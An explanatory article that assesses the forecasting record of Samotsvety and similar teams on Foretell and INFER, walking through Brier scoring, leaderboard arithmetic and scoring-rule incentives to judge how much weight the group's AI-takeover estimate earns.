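# How accurate are Samotsvety and similar forecasting teams, and how much weight do their AI catastrophe estimates earn?

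## The teams, the platforms and how forecasts are scored

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small group of mostly part-time forecasters who assign probabilities to future events. In *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (2022), co-founder Eli Lifland reported that eleven members together gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers never intended) by 2100. Samotsvety won the team rankings in the first two seasons of Foretell, a public forecasting platform that began at Georgetown University. The group's home page opens with the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that "the science has spoken" if tournaments exist to reveal whom to trust.

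Nobody can yet score the group's 25% estimate of an AI takeover before 2100, and if the takeover happens, quite possibly nobody will be alive to score it. The group does have several years of results on smaller questions that resolve within months. Whether those results are good evidence about its AI forecasts depends on who earned them, which questions were on the platform, and what the platform's scores measure.

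### Samotsvety

The group began in 2020, when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Lifland forecast as a team on Foretell. Vanessa Pineda, who worked for the company that operated the platform, interviewed Sempere that autumn. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) reports that he then ranked first among more than 500 people who had received scores on 20 questions. Each week the three teammates picked two questions, researched them separately, and discussed their answers for about an hour on Sunday. Sempere told Pineda that they rarely arrived at the same estimate. Researching separately is probably a good idea, because people who talk first are apt to make the same mistake, while those who work alone make partly different ones that can cancel when they pool their estimates.

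Sempere started from a base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before, and then adjusted for whatever made the present case different. Where he could find no useful history, he liked to use a rule of thumb from Laplace. In Pineda's version of the rule, something that has failed to happen for four weeks running has a one-in-five chance of happening in the fifth, though the textbook formula gives one in six. He then revised his forecasts about once a week, often by less than five percentage points. The other leading forecasters Pineda interviewed also started from base rates and made frequent small updates. One of them was Molly Hickman, a computer science student new to this kind of forecasting who later joined Samotsvety.

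The team grew by invitation. Lifland writes that most of the newcomers had strong records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with a few from Foretell's successor or from Metaculus, another public forecasting site. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections, and he concedes that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* now profiles sixteen people.

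That growth makes the team's victories harder to use as evidence for the AI estimate. Samotsvety describes the team that won on Foretell as Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland. The AI estimate came from those three and eight others, who built their records mostly on other sites, answering different questions against different competitors. Those records may well be just as good, and Lifland thinks the group as a whole is excellent, but the team victories are not evidence of the other eight's skill.

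The group followed roughly its old routine for the AI estimate. Over a few weekly meetings, members went section by section through a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Lifland says most of them had at least read it, though those short of time may have skimmed it or watched a presentation instead. About five members had some expertise in AI.

### The platform

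Foretell was a pilot project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies technology and national security. Its guiding question, according to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), was what the technology-security landscape would look like in 2025. Experts proposed a "scenario", such as a new Cold War between the United States and China, and listed "predictors" of it, such as rising tension between the two countries. The project then turned each predictor into "metrics" that people could check within three to 18 months, such as the value of US-China trade by the end of 2020 or whether fighting would break out in the South China Sea by the end of September 2020. Every forecast question on Foretell was one of these metrics, so forecasters never answered the guiding question directly. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, explained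 to policymakers how to link the answers back to the scenarios.

The AI estimate looks much more like a scenario than a metric, and its horizon is nearly eight decades. Foretell's designers used metrics because they did not expect a crowd to forecast even a five-year scenario all at once.

The platform got new operators in January 2022. Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, announced that the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security would run it with Cultivate Labs, the company behind the software. The platform was renamed INFER, the foundation Open Philanthropy funded it, and US government policymakers would now define the questions. More than 2,000 people had taken part by then. The research institute RAND partnered with Cultivate Labs in February 2024, and the renamed RAND Forecasting Initiative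 launched that September, according to RAND (2024), *2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*.

The platform has closed, and its site is now a permanent read-only archive, according to an undated notice from RAND. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters submitted about 201,000 forecasts, and the platform scored 298 of the 409 questions it published. The archive keeps the leaderboards, which show the usernames people chose, and the scored questions, with their outcomes and how the crowd's forecast moved. RAND does not list individual forecasts among the things it preserved, so a reader can look up where somebody finished but probably cannot recalculate the score.

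### Other groups

Several other sets of skilled forecasters matter for comparison, and their names are easy to mix up.

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It introduced the title "superforecaster" for the top 1–2% of its participants over hundreds of geopolitical questions, and its successor company still awards the title.

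The Pro Forecasters were a separate group that Foretell, and later INFER, paid to forecast regularly. *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (Pineda, 2021) describes the first cohort of 50. Most had taken part extensively in the first season and scored well on at least ten questions, and a few places went to people who ranked highly on other sites. They committed to at least ten hours a month. By 2025, RAND's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* offered a modest $200 a month. Outscoring this group therefore means doing better than forecasters the platform had already picked for their strong results.

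The Metaculus Pros are about two dozen professionals drawn from the site's very best forecasters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Metaculus hires them out to clients and has used them, for instance, to forecast respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Swift Centre also works with experienced forecasters. The Sentinel team watches for large-scale catastrophes and publishes a weekly brief on global risks. Sempere founded it with Rai Sur (Sempere and Sur, 2024, *Sentinel Funding Memo*).

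These groups share members. Of the sixteen people whom Samotsvety profiles, eight are superforecasters, four have been Pro Forecasters on INFER and two forecast for the Swift Centre. If Samotsvety and a panel of superforecasters agree, that is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because some people may have answered in both groups.

### The scores

A forecaster on INFER entered a probability from 0 to 100%, wrote a short rationale, and could revise the number at any time. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) states that only the last forecast of each day counted toward the score and that nobody could withdraw from a question after answering it. Once the answer was known, the staff resolved the question and the site calculated a Brier score for everyone who had forecast on it.

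The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in a meteorology journal in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a forecast *f* is the squared gap between the two, and the score for a set of N questions is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was completely confident in the wrong answer every time. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, according to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*.

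Brier scores are reported on two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question it counts the same error once for "yes" and again for "no". Scores then run from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. The other version counts the error only once, so its scores are half as large. Both versions rank forecasters identically on yes-or-no questions, but a 0.2 on the original scale is a much better result than a 0.2 on the other.

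The *relative* Brier score is a forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's on the same questions, so a number below zero means better than the crowd. Here is a made-up example with three questions, on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Outcome | Forecaster said | Crowd said | Forecaster's Brier | Crowd's Brier | Relative Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Did not happen | 10% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
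| Did not happen | 70% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 | +0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.167 | +0.013 |

The forecaster beat the crowd on two questions out of three but still came out slightly behind, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. INFER's leaderboards showed the sum of these relative scores as "net Brier points", which would be +0.04 in this example.

Beating "the crowd" can mean two things. Pineda explains a negative relative score as outperforming "the median crowd accuracy", which seems to mean doing better than a typical participant. INFER also published a crowd forecast, initially the mean of everyone's forecasts, which is usually harder to beat because individual errors partly cancel in the mean. A negative score on Pineda's definition doesn't show that someone beat this crowd forecast, and a reader deciding whom to listen to would want to know about both comparisons.

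Why square the gap at all? Because it makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but types in *q*. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and the first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this feature, where reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, is a *proper scoring rule*. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the site charged the plain gap instead of its square, the same person would expect 0.42 from answering honestly and 0.30 from saying 100%, so the rule would be teaching people to exaggerate. Questions about the end of the world break the guarantee in another way. A commenter under Lifland's post mentions the running joke that, if the world ends, nobody loses points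 for having said it wouldn't.

Because of the other term, *p*(1 − *p*), a raw Brier score means little without the question set. This term is the error that remains even for a forecaster who knows the exact odds. It is 0.25 for a coin flip but less than 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. A mediocre forecaster who only predicts very unlikely events can easily get a lower score than an excellent one who predicts toss-ups.

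Samotsvety's own profiles show why a Brier score, where lower is better, should be compared with the median. On Good Judgment Open, the member who goes by belikewater has a score of 0.208 and Vidur Kapur has 0.276, but the group lists median scores of 0.253 and 0.372 for comparison. Kapur did better relative to the competition, with an error that was 74% of the median, compared with 82% for belikewater. (The site probably uses the 0-to-2 scale, because a median of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale would be worse than saying 50% every time.) More recent scoring systems try to adjust for question difficulty directly. Epoch AI describes one such system in ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

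People often confuse *calibration* with accuracy. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of the questions on a site resolve "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, but gives no information about which questions will resolve "yes". Calibration is also a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single 25% forecast about a single century can't be well or badly calibrated. Readers can only check how the forecaster's other 25% forecasts turned out and hope that this one is similar.

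That hope is less justified when the other forecasts concern different subjects. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

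## Reading the Foretell and INFER results

Samotsvety earned its reputation over two seasons on Foretell. The first ran from 24 February 2020 to 31 March 2021, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the second ran from then until the end of 2021. Each season had its own leaderboard, which ranked teams by *cumulative score*, the sum of their relative Brier scores. A team score of −0.912 is therefore the sum of a season's mostly small leads over the typical participant, and it depends on how many questions the team answered as well as how accurate its answers were.

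Samotsvety lists its 2020 score as −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team. The group has published two different sets of numbers for 2021, one in Samotsvety (2022), a September 2022 version of its achievements page, and the other in a later version of the same page. Both include a score for the Pro Forecasters.

| | 2020 | 2021, September 2022 version | 2021, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
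| Samotsvety | −0.912 | −2.43 | −3.259 |
| Second-best team | −0.062 | −1.039 | −0.889 |
| Pro Forecasters | no team yet | +0.064 | −0.267 |
| Samotsvety's lead over the second team | 0.850 | 1.391 | 2.370 |
| Samotsvety's score divided by the second team's | 14.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

### Why the 2021 scores changed

Samotsvety is first in both versions, but the scores changed a lot between them, and Samotsvety doesn't explain why. Its score improved by 0.829 and the Pro Forecasters' by 0.331, while the second team's got worse by 0.150 (if it was still the same team).

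Late questions are the obvious possible explanation. Cultivate Labs' *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021) announced that the new leaderboard would cover questions resolved between April and December, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's score list for Misha Yagudin's 2021 season includes an antitrust question that closed in September 2023. Similarly, INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) put the Pro Forecasters' team score at −0.779 as of 22 December and warned that rankings would change in January because many questions closed at the end of the year. By March, the team's score for that season was −1.04, according to INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023).

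So season scores did keep changing after the season ended, but it's less clear that they could have changed this much. Only four of the questions on Yagudin's list closed after September 2022, and together they improved his score by about 0.09. His teammates may well have answered others, but the team would have needed 14 to 21 late questions to gain 0.829 at a lead of 0.04 to 0.06 per question, roughly what Yagudin and Lifland managed.

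A change in the team's membership might also explain some of the difference between the two scores. The September 2022 version lists three individual ranks for the 2021 season, and the later version lists four, though Samotsvety still describes the team as having three members. Perhaps somebody added Molly Hickman to the team on the site and the software recalculated the score, but the real reason is unknown. It seems safest to treat the two scores as a range and to distrust any conclusion that depends on using one rather than the other.

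### "Twice as good"

In an endorsement on Samotsvety's home page, Scott Alexander writes that the team won by an "absolutely obscene margin" and was "around twice as good as the next-best team". He put the second phrase in quotation marks and almost certainly got it from the team. In September 2022, Samotsvety's page had a screenshot of the 2021 leaderboard, with a caption in which the team called itself "a bit more than twice as good" as the runner-up. That is the ratio of the two teams' scores, −2.43 divided by −1.039, or 2.3.

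Dividing one relative Brier score by another is a bad idea, even though the arithmetic is right. Zero on this scale means "as good as the typical participant", so the ratio depends heavily on how close the runner-up was to typical. In 2020 the second team was barely better than typical, so Samotsvety comes out 15 times as good, even though its lead that season was the smallest of the three in the table. Dividing by the Pro Forecasters' September 2022 score gives −38, which can't be read as "times as good" because the two scores have opposite signs.

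Samotsvety's error was well over half the second team's, although "twice as good" probably makes readers imagine half the error. Suppose that both teams answered the same 50 questions in 2021, and that the typical participant's Brier score averaged 0.30. (Both numbers are invented, though 0.30 is close to the median scores that Samotsvety quotes from Good Judgment Open.) On the September 2022 figures, Samotsvety's average would be 0.251 and the second team's 0.279, so Samotsvety's error would be 10% lower. On the later figures, it would be 17% lower. That is a solid win over another above-average team.

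The absolute gaps are more informative when compared with the spread of individual scores. One forecaster in the RAND archive finished 328th out of 397 in the 2021 season with a score of +1.317, and Hickman finished near the top with about −1.6, so a poor individual season and an excellent one were around three points apart. Samotsvety's lead of 1.4 to 2.4 points over the second team is large by comparison. Team scores may not work quite like individual ones, though, so it is better to look at the lead question by question.

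### The lead per question

Nobody has published the number of questions behind the team scores, but the archive has question lists for individual members. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Yagudin's scores on 15 questions in the 2020 season total −0.587, an average of −0.039. In the 2021 season, his scores on at least 27 questions total about −1.00, an average of −0.037. Lifland did somewhat better, with an average RAND Forecasting Initiative score of −0.061 over 20 questions that closed in January and February 2022, most of them about events in 2021.

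The team must have had at least as many scored questions in 2021 as Yagudin did, so 27 is the minimum. This is how the lead would look for that number and two larger ones, assuming that the second team answered equally many:

| Scored questions in 2021 | Lead over the typical participant, per question | Lead over the second team, per question |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.090 to 0.121 | 0.052 to 0.088 |
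| 50 | 0.049 to 0.065 | 0.028 to 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.024 to 0.033 | 0.014 to 0.024 |

The middle row best matches Yagudin's and Lifland's individual results. Lifland's list for 2020 has 21 to 40 questions, which would put the team's lead over the typical participant between 0.02 and 0.04 per question. The lead could be even smaller if his two teammates answered questions that he skipped.

A lead of 0.05 per question was a meaningful advantage over the typical participant, though not necessarily over the crowd forecast. A forecast that is off from the exact odds by *d* adds *d*² to the expected Brier score, or 2*d*² on the 0-to-2 scale. Foretell probably used the 0-to-2 scale, since it ran on the same software as Good Judgment Open. On that scale, a forecaster who knew the exact odds would lead by 0.05 against someone who was typically off by 16 percentage points. (On the 0-to-1 scale, it would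 be 22 points.) Real forecasters don't know the exact odds, so the typical participant must have been off by more than that.

The lead also looks like more than luck. Across the 42 questions from Yagudin's two seasons, it averaged 0.038, with a standard error (how far chance alone would typically move an average) of about 0.011. That calculation treats the questions as fully independent, which they weren't, and Yagudin's scores attract attention in the first place because his team won. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a lead more than three times its standard error. He beat the typical participant on 37 of the 42 questions.

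Many of those wins were tiny. On 11 of the 27 questions from 2021, Yagudin's score differed from the typical participant's by less than 0.01. Nearly all of these were about whether Chinese forces would attack or seize something in the next few months, and presumably almost everybody said no. The lead came from a smaller group of questions where people disagreed, such as whether NVIDIA would acquire the chip designer Arm (a difference of 0.195) or whether the United States would have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022 (0.165).

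Visas seem to have been one of the team's weak spots. Yagudin did worse than the typical participant on both of his 2021-season questions about H-1B work visas for employees of big technology companies, and Lifland did worse on the one that was among his 20. Lifland's worst result on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's main list for 2020 was a loss of 0.223 on the share of O-1 visas going to Chinese nationals. On other subjects, the teammates' results differed. On whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022, Lifland scored 0.130 better than the typical participant and Yagudin scored 0.022 worse.

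### Individual ranks

In the 2020 season the three teammates finished 5th, 6th and 7th. Nuño Sempere, who finished 5th, had been first in November 2020, when Pineda interviewed him. That month, in *Progress open thread November 2020* (2020), he wrote that two questions had just moved him up from second. He had predicted that China would not put an American company on its new list of "unreliable entities" before the US election, and that no private messages from the July 2020 Twitter hack would leak.

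Moves like that were easy in the first season because it had so few questions. Yagudin gained 0.150 from the Twitter question. His biggest gain, 0.239, came from a question on whether Microsoft would announce a deal to buy TikTok by mid-September 2020, and three questions produced 84% of his total for the season. Hickman was one place behind him with −0.529, and without the TikTok question he would have been well below her.

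The 2021 season is better evidence because it had more ranked forecasters (397, up from 152) and, judging by Yagudin's list, more questions. The first season's ranking probably left out people who had answered only a few questions, since Pineda had counted over 500 people with scores in November 2020. In September 2022, Samotsvety reported that Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland held 1st, 3rd and 4th place for the 2021 season. Hickman, whom the group by then also listed as a member, was 2nd. The same four held the top four places on the site's all-time leaderboard.

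The three founders were already a team and near the top before the 2021 season began. People picked for extreme results usually do worse the next time, because luck helped them the first time (*regression to the mean*). The founders should have dropped if their first season had been mostly luck, but they rose from 5th, 6th and 7th to higher places in a larger field.

Some of the exact ranks are doubtful, because the later version of the team's page contradicts itself:

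- Lifland's profile has him first in both seasons individually, but the team's summary has nobody above 5th in 2020. He was probably 6th. Yagudin's profile has him 7th that season, and Sempere's "top 5" matches the 5th place. Questions that resolved late can't have lifted Lifland to first afterwards, since the last one on his 2020 list closed on 1 April 2021.
- The summary now gives 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th for the 2021 season. Hickman's profile has her 4th, with a score of −1.624 where the earlier version had −1.684. That leaves 5th for Yagudin, but his profile still has him 3rd, which is also what it had in September 2022. Most likely nobody updated it.

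None of this matters much for judging the team's skill, because the 2021 places are all in the top 2% of the field and the 2020 places are all in the top 5%. It does suggest that the archived leaderboards are a better source for exact ranks than the profiles.

### How strong were the other teams?

Hickman, a student, had a better individual score in 2021 than the second-best team, on either set of figures. Whether this shows that the competition was weak depends on how the site calculated team scores, which INFER's staff didn't explain on the help page. They wrote only that team rankings updated whenever the site scored a question.

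The team's score cannot be the sum of its members' totals. In 2020 Yagudin had −0.587 and both of his teammates ranked above him, so their three totals must add up to −1.76 or better, but the team's score was only −0.912.

A plain average of the three totals doesn't fit well either. In September 2022, Hickman was second for the 2021 season with −1.684, and two of the three teammates were behind her. For the three to average −2.43, the leader would have needed about −3.9, more than twice anyone else's score on the site. That is possible, but it would be strange for Samotsvety to list Hickman's score and omit a much better one.

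The site could have averaged the members' scores on each question and then added up those averages, which would fit the published numbers. When teammates answer partly different questions, this method gives a total between the average of their individual totals and the sum of those totals. Other methods, such as scoring the team's pooled forecast, could also produce the published numbers.

If the site did average by question, Hickman's lead over the second team is unremarkable. It would mean that one of the best individuals on the platform had a better season than a typical member of that team. A large team could include several forecasters as good as Hickman and still get a mediocre score, because its weaker members would lower the average, which wouldn't happen to a team of three excellent forecasters. So we can't tell from the team table whether Samotsvety's rivals were weak or strong.

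### The Pro Forecasters

The best available comparison on the same platform is with the 50 Pro Forecasters of 2021. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) reports that they made 45% of all forecasts that season and wrote more than 10,000 rationales. They were more accurate than the wider crowd, with some of the largest margins on "China & Tech" and "Tech & International Relations".

One of INFER's two example questions from these topics was about how many top Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls in 2021. Lifland beat the typical participant by 0.291 on it, his largest lead on the list of 20. The other example is odd because it was about a change to US student visa rules by July 2020, and the first Pro Forecasters only started in 2021. INFER may have chosen that example carelessly. But if the comparison did include first-season questions, it would overstate the Pro Forecasters' skill,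 since most of them were chosen for doing well that season.

Samotsvety's figures for the Pro Forecasters look worse than INFER's description. In September 2022 the Pro Forecasters' team score was +0.064, slightly worse than the typical participant's, and their later score of −0.267 is only slightly better than typical. The two accounts may not conflict, because INFER may have compared the Pro Forecasters with everyone else. The site was largely comparing them with each other, since they made nearly half of its forecasts, and this limited how much better than the crowd they could score.

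Samotsvety finished 2.5 to 3.0 points ahead of the Pro Forecasters, or 0.05 to 0.06 per question if there were about 50 questions. I find that lead hard to dismiss because the Pro Forecasters had good records and competed on the same site in the same season. But this compares three people with the team score of about 50 people. It doesn't show that Samotsvety would have beaten the best three Pro Forecasters, or a pooled forecast from all of them. The individual ranking helps a little, since Lifland and his teammates ranked above nearly all the Pro Forecasters. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland was pleased to be first on the overall leaderboard given that about 50 Pro Forecasters had competed in 2021.

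None of the three founders lists any time as a Pro Forecaster, and neither does Hickman, who was a volunteer "ambassador" for the platform in 2020. One later member, Chinmay Ingalagavi, probably was a Pro Forecaster in 2021. His profile lists the role together with a top-25 finish in 2021 and 2022, but he wasn't yet on Samotsvety's page in September 2022. Samotsvety and the Pro Forecasters therefore seem to have been separate groups that season, which makes the comparison cleaner than later ones.

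Samotsvety and the Pro Forecasters overlapped in 2022, since Samotsvety member Jonathan Mann was a Pro Forecaster by that September. The Pro Forecaster programme had also grown to 86 people, who forecast on 233 questions. As a team, they did much better than the 2021 group, finishing second with a score of −1.04. INFER doesn't name the winning team. Samotsvety says it held first place for 2022 despite forecasting less, which would be consistent with the Pro Forecasters finishing second, but it has published no score for that season. The top individual was a Pro Forecaster with the username Cassandra.

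## Separating accuracy from what else the score rewards

Accurate forecasts raised a forecaster's cumulative score on Foretell, but so did answering more questions and answering them sooner. On some questions, forecasters could also gain by entering a probability they didn't believe. Following a forecast through the scoring helps show how much of Samotsvety's lead came from accuracy.

### From a daily forecast to a leaderboard score

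Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out the scoring formula in Cultivate Labs' software, which Foretell used, after calculating scores from tournaments they had held on two Cultivate sites. It works like this:

1. The site takes a person's last forecast of the day and carries it forward to each later day, until the person changes it or the question closes.
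2. It calculates a Brier score for each of those days.
3. It subtracts the median Brier score of everyone who had a forecast on the question that day.
4. It averages the daily differences and multiplies the average by the person's participation rate, meaning the share of the question's open days on which they had a forecast.
5. It adds up the results across questions.

In a hypothetical example, a yes-or-no question stays open for ten days and resolves "yes". A forecaster enters 60% on day 3 and 80% on day 7, while the median forecast stays at 50%.

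| Days | Forecast | Forecaster's Brier | Median Brier | Difference per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | | 0.50 | | 0 |
| 3–6 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.72 |
| 7–10 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.42 | −1.68 |

The total is −2.40, and dividing by the ten days gives a score of −0.24. If the forecaster had entered the same 60% on day 1, the score would have been −0.276.

The table uses the 0-to-2 scale, as Schuler and colleagues do. The archive shows that the platform used this scale in its later years. One forecaster there lost 1.646 points on whether the United States would strike Iran before August 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That loss would be impossible on the 0-to-1 scale, where the maximum is 1 point per question.

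Published descriptions disagree about the baseline in step 3. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), by Sempere (the Samotsvety co-founder) and Lawsen, uses the mean of everyone's individual scores in one proof and the score of the crowd forecast in another formula. A third option, the median, has the best support. It comes from Schuler and colleagues, who worked with real scores, and from Pineda's description of Foretell.

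### Copying the crowd

The baseline matters because one of these three versions would hand out free points. Suppose two people put an event at 20% and 60%, and somebody with no opinion copies their average, 40%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the scores are:

| Outcome | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 60% | Mean of the two scores | Copier at 40% | Copier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
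| Does not happen | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The copier beats the mean score by 0.04 whatever the outcome. Over 80 such questions, the copier would reach −3.2 without any insight, almost exactly Samotsvety's later figure for 2021. On Foretell's scale the lead doubles, so 40 questions would be enough. Sempere and Lawsen prove that in general, copying the average forecast never does worse than the mean individual score. The copier's lead equals the variance of the forecasts, so it grows as people disagree more.

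That guarantee holds only if the baseline is the mean of individual scores. If the site instead subtracts the crowd forecast's score, a forecaster who copies the crowd gets zero.

With a median baseline, the result depends on the type of question. On a yes-or-no question, the person with the middle forecast also has the middle score, so the baseline is the score of the median forecast. (With an even number of people, it is the average of the two middle scores.) Copying the median therefore gains nothing, while copying the mean can gain or lose points. If a third forecaster at 20% is added to the example, the mean falls to 33%, and someone who copies it gains 0.196 if the event happens and loses 0.071 if it doesn't.

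This makes a good score on yes-or-no questions more impressive than "better than the typical participant" suggests. The median forecast is a kind of crowd forecast, and probably a decent one.

Copying the crowd can still beat the median score on questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose three people each put 80% on a different one of three ranges and 10% on each of the others. Whichever range is right, two of the three score 1.46 on the 0-to-2 scale, so the median is 1.46. Somebody who copies the crowd's average, one-third on each range, scores a better 0.67. The example is extreme, but it shows that a median baseline doesn't always remove the advantage of copying.

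Questions like that were common on Foretell. Of the 20 questions on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's main list of Eli Lifland's 2020 scores, 16 asked for a number or a date and presumably offered several ranges. The same was true of 14 of the 20 questions on his list for January and February 2022.

If Lifland's lead came from these free points, it should have been larger on the questions with several answers. Across the two lists, however, it averaged 0.033 on those 30 questions and 0.054 on the ten yes-or-no questions. Ten questions are too few to prove much, but the difference is the opposite of what the copying explanation implies.

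### Answering more questions, sooner

On a site that ranks people by their average Brier score, good forecasters can protect their rank by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Averaging relative scores creates a similar incentive, because a question where a forecaster expects only a small lead can pull down their average. Adding up relative scores, as Foretell did, removes this incentive because any expected lead raises the forecaster's expected total.

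The disadvantage is that the total now depends on activity. For example, two teams might each have a lead of 0.06 per question whenever they have a forecast in place. One team answers 50 questions on the day they open and gets −3.0. The other answers 25, joining each halfway through, and gets −0.75. The first team would look four times as good on the leaderboard, even though the two are equally accurate.

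Samotsvety's score was 3.7 times the second team's in the later 2021 figures. Greater activity could in principle explain that entire ratio, and there is no way to rule this out without question counts or participation rates for the two teams.

Gregory Lewis, who works in biosecurity and later joined Samotsvety, made this criticism of leaderboards in 2020, using Good Judgment Open as his example. He pointed out that for someone who is already beating the crowd, the accuracy score partly measures activity. Such a forecaster can improve their rank by answering every question as soon as it opens, which isn't a sign of good judgment.

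His condition that the person is already beating the crowd is important, because activity multiplies whatever lead or deficit a forecaster has. In Schuler and colleagues' example, someone who gives 75% to the correct answer for two days scores −0.5, and someone who does so only on the second day scores −0.25. Two people who give it 25% over the same periods score +0.5 and +0.25. The researchers object to the last pair of scores because the person who was wrong only on the second day had more information and less excuse. So a busy team of poor forecasters would finish near the bottom.

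Answering more questions doesn't by itself improve an average score, so averages let us check the founders' accuracy separately from how many questions they answered. On Good Judgment Open, Samotsvety lists average Brier scores of 0.185 for Misha Yagudin, 0.206 for Nuño Sempere and 0.230 for Lifland, against medians of 0.275, 0.290 and 0.301. They beat the medians by 0.07 to 0.09 per question. If the figures are right, this is decent evidence that the three are more accurate than most people on that site, but it doesn't tell us how they compare with the second-best team on Foretell.

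Participation also affects the per-question leads on Foretell, but in the other direction. Yagudin's average lead of about 0.04 is reduced by any days on which he had no forecast. If he typically joined halfway through a question, his lead on the days he took part was about 0.08.

The score also rewards keeping forecasts up to date. Because the site carries old forecasts forward, the median on a given day includes numbers that people entered weeks ago and forgot about. (By September 2024 the platform let people quit a question, according to the later version of the INFER help page.) Someone who returned weekly could beat many of these old forecasts by reading the news. They could also gain by lowering their forecast as a deadline approached and nothing happened, though Lewis thought such gains were pretty minor.

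Keeping up with the news is a skill, and it makes forecasts more useful to policymakers. But it is less relevant to a probability for 2100 that a team publishes once, before most of the relevant events have happened.

### A rule that rewards exaggeration

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by entering the probabilities they believe. Sempere and Lawsen prove that Foretell's version was not proper because of how it treated questions that closed early.

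Their example is a question that stays open for a year unless the event happens. The event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, which would close the question with a "yes". Otherwise it will never happen, and everybody will know this once the two weeks are over. What probability should a forecaster enter at the start?

If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's entire life, so the opening forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't happen, the opening forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52, and the forecaster can enter 0% for the other 50. Entering *x* at the start therefore gives an expected score, on the 0-to-1 scale, of

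0.1 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *x*²

This is lowest when

*x* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74

So a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by entering 74%. Entering 10% gives an expected score of 0.081, and entering 74% improves it to 0.026. On Foretell's scale, that is a gain of 0.11 on one question, almost twice Lifland's average lead on his early-2022 list.

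The distortion gets worse as the window in which the event can happen gets shorter. If the event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, the same formula gives a best entry of about 88%. In a milder case from the paper, where an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and none in the second half, the best entry is 75%.

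Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove the incentive, because the crowd's score doesn't depend on what the forecaster enters. Dividing by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length would remove the incentive. The first two weeks would then have the same weight in both outcomes, and 10% would again be the best answer.

These incentives can affect forecasters who haven't worked them out. Sempere and Lawsen discuss a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's forecast started too high, as the formula would encourage, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt anyone inflated it deliberately. People may notice which kinds of forecast earn good scores and make more of them.

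Yagudin did think about the points. On a Foretell question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025, he commented, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." He added that a "no" was likely to take years, and that by then he wouldn't care about his Foretell predictions.

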